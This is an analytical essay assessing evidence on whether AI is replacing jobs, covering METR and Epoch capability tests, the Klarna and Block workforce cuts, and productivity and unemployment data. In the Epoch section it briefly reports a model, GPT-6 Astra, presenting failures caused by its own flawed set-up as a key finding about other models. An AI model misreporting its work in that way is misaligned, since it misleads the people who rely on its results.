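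METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress where a computer can check the answer. Models do less well on work that requires judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The best models had nevertheless moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such tasks within a year. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is simple in mathematics and programming but much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm. This difficulty gives Marcus a better reason than jaggedness alone to doubt that programmers' experience will carry over to other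 professions.

### METR's trial with programmers

Time horizons describe AI working alone, but in 2025 METR also ran a randomized trial of people working with it. Marcus accused Shumer of ignoring this trial. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

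The trial's more lasting result is that even experts can be wrong about whether a tool is saving them time. Shumer's essay is open to the same error because it rested largely on his own experience of the tools. The slowdown applies to the AI of early 2025 and to people who knew their own code unusually well, who had less to gain from help than a newcomer would.

METR began a second experiment later in 2025, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the results understated its benefit. In February 2026 METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but it could not tell from the data by how much. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions another approach, automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. Marcus was right to cite the earlier trial against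 self-reported gains, but that trial is weak evidence that AI slows programmers down now.

METR's most recent work on AI and programming examined research as a whole. METR judged that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. AI speeding up AI research is the mechanism that McCrory said could bring about Amodei's scenario. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, which makes the evidence hard for outsiders to weigh. A doubling in the pace of AI progress does not mean that each programmer works twice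 as fast.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tried to automate some of its employees' regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the models' work against the same requirements they would apply to a colleague's. In October 2026 the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. The newer models in Hong's November test also fell short of the standard for employees.

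The missing requirements can be the important ones. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who did not examine the set-up would have drawn a false conclusion. Fable 5.1's main fault in a design task was easier to spot. It put so much into a chart that the chart was hard to read.

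These results, which come from more recent models than the ones Marcus was writing about, support his claim that AI seldom replaces a whole worker. However, AI failed every task partly because of which tasks were included. Epoch had dropped one task, producing basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers remove tasks once AI can do them, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unready, even while people hand over more of their work to it.

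An AI may save time even on a task it fails. But Hong and colleagues point out that a person would still have to find and fix each mistake in work that met 65% of the requirements. Whether this is quicker than starting afresh depends on how long the checking takes, which the test did not measure.

### From test scores to jobs

These tests can refute some strong claims, such as that current AI does all the work of a research analyst unaided (the Epoch results) or that it can complete almost no professional projects (the Remote Labor Index). They can also show how quickly an ability is improving. Estimating job losses from the scores is much harder, and the estimates can be too high or too low.

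Tests tend to overstate AI's ability because their tasks are tidier than ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the human times it uses as a standard are those of someone with the context of a new employee or outside contractor. Someone who has spent years in a job knows more, such as which client always pays late or why a colleague wrote a strange piece of code. METR found that AI performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has reported that its models do less well on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Most jobs also require dealing with other people, which the Remote Labor Index excludes by design.

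The same tests can understate the effect on employment, since most of them measure whether AI can finish a task alone. If an architect gets a usable floor plan from AI and spends an hour correcting it, the index counts the task as a failure of automation, but her firm may need fewer junior staff. Marcus's distinction between tasks and jobs therefore applies to low scores as well as high ones. Neither the earlier pass rate of 4% nor the current rate of 41.3% shows how much work is safe or how many freelancers will lose their income.

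METR's programming tasks and Epoch's research tasks provide only indirect evidence about accounting, the profession Marcus chose as his example. Neither test measures how much an incorrect tax return would cost.

Test scores also don't measure how customers will respond when work becomes cheaper. A test uses a fixed list of projects, but clients can ask for more projects, larger ones or different ones. *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's study with Upwork, the platform that supplied the index's projects, reports that demand for freelance work is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and other freelance work could decline even as AI-related projects grow.

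## Evidence from companies, productivity studies and employment data

### Klarna

Marcus uses the term "Klarna Effect" for layoffs that companies attribute to AI and later have to undo. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the Swedish payments company Klarna, said in 2023 that he wanted the company to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). Early in 2024 Klarna announced that a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. It had also stopped hiring, and by December 2024 it had taken on nobody for a year, according to Ivanova's *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (2025).

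In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said Klarna had given too much weight to cost and had ended up with "lower quality". He promised customers would always be able to reach a person. Marcus treats this as a failed attempt to replace workers, but the reversal was small. Ivanova reports that Klarna had recruited two freelance agents for a trial in which people work remotely and choose their own hours. A spokesperson said that, apart from such freelancers, Klarna still did not replace employees who left.

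Siemiatkowski hoped the new arrangement would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" Klarna used through outside contractors, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. So people had been answering Klarna's customers all along. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the chatbot in 2024 and found that it recited the company's documents accurately and quickly passed him to a person. A chatbot like that could handle 700 agents' worth of easy questions and still leave the hard ones to thousands of people, much as Marcus's account of jagged AI would suggest.

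The first version of Marcus's April 2026 article said that Klarna had laid off workers whose jobs AI could do. Fortune later corrected the article to say that Klarna had frozen hiring but made no layoffs. A freeze can still shrink a company quickly. Klarna's CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, puts natural attrition at about 20% of staff a year (Munis, 2026, *Klarna’s CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*). At that rate, a company of 5,500 people that replaced nobody would have about 2,800 after three years (5,500 × 0.8³).

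Klarna's workforce followed almost exactly that path. It fell from about 5,500 to below 3,000, according to Computer Weekly, which also reports that AI was doing the work of 853 full-time staff by November 2025. Morningstar's *Klarna Group PLC* has since listed 2,831 employees, so the workforce kept shrinking after Klarna went back to recruiting people. Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, again without layoffs.

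The business did not visibly suffer. Klarna (2026) reported in February that revenue rose 104% from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025, while operating expenses fell 8%. In May, Klarna (2026) reported that it had 21% more active customers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier but spent only 8% more on customer service and operations. On these figures, Klarna is a poor example of the effect Marcus named after it. The company changed course over the quality of its customer service, but it has not rebuilt its workforce.

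Klarna credits AI for the savings and cites its revenue per employee as proof. But customers also took out more of its longer-term loans, which raises that ratio too. The Star reports that Klarna outsourced more of its operations during leaner times, which lowers its headcount even though people still do the work. The company's figures don't separate jobs replaced by software from jobs moved to contractors.

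### Block

Marcus's other example is Block, the company behind the payment services Square and Cash App. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced he was cutting the workforce from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. According to NewsX, he told staff that the business was strong and gross profit was growing, but that AI tools had developed rapidly and changed what the company needed. Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next day (Kurtenbach, 2026).

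Marcus wrote that some people saw Block's cuts as an attempt to regain investors' confidence after its share price had fallen. He argued that in many cases AI may be a "fig leaf" for layoffs caused by poor results or earlier overhiring. Block's recent history gives this some support. The company had been restructuring since 2024 while its shares lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). Less than three weeks before the announcement, it was already warning hundreds of employees that they might lose their jobs, Mascarenhas and Mason reported in *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (2026).

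Dorsey later explained on a podcast how he had arrived at the number. He and his colleagues asked how few people Block needed to keep its services running, then to comply with regulators, and finally to meet its promises to investors and rebuild the company around AI. They imagined founding the company today with the latest AI tools, Fortune (2026) reports, and concluded that it could do without 40% of its staff. But an overstaffed company that asked the same questions would find people to cut even without AI, so the exercise cannot separate the effect of AI from that of overstaffing.

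Block's chief financial officer, Amrita Ahuja, denied that the cuts were about "bloat". She expected gross profit per employee to double from $1 million in 2025 to about $2 million in 2026 if the company met its targets, according to Fortune (2026). The job cuts account for most of that increase. Going from 10,000 employees to 6,000 raises the figure by two-thirds even if gross profit stays the same, and growth of about 20% in gross profit would supply the rest. The increase is less informative than whether Block meets its targets without rehiring and whether its remaining staff use AI for the work their colleagues used to do.

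Marcus said only that AI "may" have been an excuse at Block, and this evidence supports no stronger claim. Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, found that investors don't generally reward companies for blaming AI, despite the jump in Block's share price. When he and his colleagues examined layoffs tied to AI, the average stock market return on the announcement was close to zero, according to Tangermann (2026), in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*.

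### Cuts based on a mistaken view of AI

Dorsey and Siemiatkowski both acted on a judgment about what AI can do, and Marcus warns junior staff that their own executives may misjudge it. A manager who wrongly believes that AI can do a junior analyst's work may leave the post empty, and an applicant would still miss out on the job. Junior posts are especially vulnerable to such errors because a firm can leave them vacant for a while before it runs short of experienced people.

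In a 2025 IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they had a clear idea of the value. Ivanova reports that only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return. The survey makes Marcus's warning plausible, but it concerns investment and does not show that these executives cut jobs for the same reason.

Premature cuts can also make AI less useful to the firm. Ma argues that layoffs tied to AI worsen employees' attitude towards it, and that this attitude is one of the strongest predictors of productivity at firms that use AI.

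If Marcus is right that executives overrate AI, a fall in junior hiring does not show that AI can do junior work. His view and Amodei's then predict much the same employment figures at first. The predictions differ later, because employers should start hiring again only if they overrated AI and find that the work suffers. Klarna went back to people for a small part of its customer service but has managed without them elsewhere, so its experience does not fully match either prediction.

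### Low use and modest productivity gains

The gap that Marcus cites against Amodei, between theoretical and observed coverage, is easiest to see in an example. Suppose an accountant's job consists of 20 tasks. If a language model could in principle help with 16 of them, the theoretical coverage is 80%. If people actually use AI for only four, the observed coverage is 20%. (Both numbers are invented, and Anthropic's own calculation is more complicated.)

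AI's errors are one possible reason for such a gap, but an accounting firm may also leave a task to people because its software does not connect to the model, a client forbids using AI, or nobody has tried it. Anthropic's measure is based on the use of its own product, so it leaves out an accountant who relies on ChatGPT. The gap also varies between occupations. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate, based on its usage data, that nearly 75% of programming tasks can be automated. Programmers adopted AI early, and other professions may be following slowly, or their work may suit AI less well.

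Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, according to Chicago Booth Review, but many people who have it use it little. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues found in *Firm Data on AI* (February 2026) that more than two-thirds of executives used AI regularly, but for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Low use would be evidence that AI's abilities are limited if it persisted after firms had tried newer models on the same tasks. A single measurement cannot show whether use is low because of such limits or because firms have been slow to start.

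The same survey produced a widely repeated finding that Tangermann reported in August 2026. Nine in ten executives said AI had had no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and about as many said the same of productivity. In this large survey, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University asked firms in four countries identical questions, and roughly 70% of the firms had adopted AI, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. But the answers were at least six months old when they made the news and predate the strongest models of 2026.

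The executives expected AI to have larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that it would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and reduce employment by 0.7%. They therefore expected a little more than half of the productivity gain to go into extra output and the rest into job cuts. If a firm lost half of its entry-level office staff, as in Amodei's forecast, and those staff were a tenth of its workforce, its employment would fall by 5%, about seven times what the executives predicted. Employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%. These are all opinions, and an executive can't observe how many people the firm would have employed without AI.

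A separate survey of American executives found somewhat larger gains. Firms attributed an average productivity increase of 1.8% to AI in 2025 and expected 3.0% in 2026, according to the *AI Survey Appendix*. A small number of firms could account for such an average. It would also be 1.8% if one firm in ten gained 18% and the others nothing. Planned spending on AI is uneven, with a median of $35,000 per firm for 2026 and a mean of $8.3 million. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the survey, found little sign of an overall fall in employment in the near term. But larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforces, and routine clerical jobs were already declining.

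In programming, a large gain at one stage of the work can shrink before it reaches the customer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The bottleneck may be work people still do, such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and judging whether the product is ready.

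The download finding is less reassuring for programmers, because it gives little sign that demand for software is growing fast enough to protect their jobs. But downloads are an imperfect measure of demand, since much commercial software never appears in a public store.

Marcus relies on a narrower set of studies. In his Fortune article, he called AI's effect on productivity and returns modest without naming a source. He cited METR's trial with programmers to argue against Shumer. In October 2026, he wrote that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, had made "a brutal case" that many of the promised benefits were not materialising. He considered this notable because Slok had at times been fairly positive about AI.

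Slok's argument, as Marcus presents it, is about AI's benefits rather than job losses, but the two are connected. If AI were already doing the work of a large share of employees, firms would be producing as much as before with far fewer people, and output per worker would jump. Modest productivity gains are therefore good evidence that mass replacement has not happened yet. They are weaker evidence about the next few years, because firms often need time to reorganise around a new technology before it raises their productivity.

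### Employment

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The rate was 4.2% in June, so it has not begun to climb towards the 10–20% that Amodei forecast, though the deadline for his forecast has not passed. A national rate cannot isolate AI's effect, because AI could destroy jobs in one industry while unrelated growth creates them in another. The rate can also stay low when employers stop hiring but keep their existing staff, and hiring did stall in November.

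Anthropic's McCrory compared workers in jobs where people use Claude to automate a large share of the tasks with workers in less exposed jobs. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, unemployment should have risen more in the exposed group. McCrory found no such difference, Lichtenberg reports. This comparison is better evidence about AI than the national unemployment rate, because a recession or a change in interest rates would affect both groups. However, the groups could differ in other ways that hide an effect.

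McCrory works for Anthropic, but his result is awkward for its chief executive, so bias towards that result is less likely. A more serious limitation is that unemployment statistics classify people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first job in accounting does not count as an unemployed accountant. The comparison also misses posts that disappear when people leave voluntarily for work elsewhere, as happened at Klarna. Such losses would appear first in hiring, and McCrory did find that hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs had weakened over the previous year.

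Figures for earlier years also show little sign of displacement. Broady and colleagues, two of whom work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that employment and wages rose between 2019 and 2024 in US occupations well suited to AI, judged by how people used Microsoft's Copilot. This is evidence against the idea that exposure to AI automatically leads to job loss, but the period includes the pandemic and its aftermath, and it ends before AI agents could do much professional work.

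Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. Even if all the workers laid off were American and still out of work, they would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate in a labour force of roughly 170 million. By comparison, US employers announced about 300,000 job cuts for all reasons in the first four months of 2026 alone.

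The count depends on what companies choose to say. It is too high if employers use AI as an excuse, as Marcus suspects of Block, and too low if they cut staff because of AI without mentioning it. A company that shrank through a hiring freeze would not appear at all. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas also suggested, in a report described by Broady and colleagues, that technology companies may be cutting jobs to pay for AI even where AI does not do the work. Oracle, for example, began layoffs in March 2026 that could affect 20,000 to 30,000 people while it was investing heavily in data centres.

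In October 2026, while listing the harms of generative AI, Marcus said its effects on employment were "mercifully" more modest than some people had expected. The national figures support him, but Goldman Sachs finds the effects concentrated in a few fields, including marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. In a memo circulated that month, the bank said they were spreading to finance, telecommunications and administrative services. Sarah Dong, a strategist at the bank, wrote that the impact had become "increasingly visible in recent months".

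Yet companies attributed only about 1,200 layoffs to AI in October, a quarter of the monthly average since May 2023. A slowdown in hiring could explain how the effect became more visible while such layoffs were few. It would also fit Goldman's finding that unemployment among early-career technology workers has risen above the average for their industry. But the figures do not show whether AI is doing the work these people would have done, whether employers merely expect it to, or whether technology companies hired too many people a few years ago.
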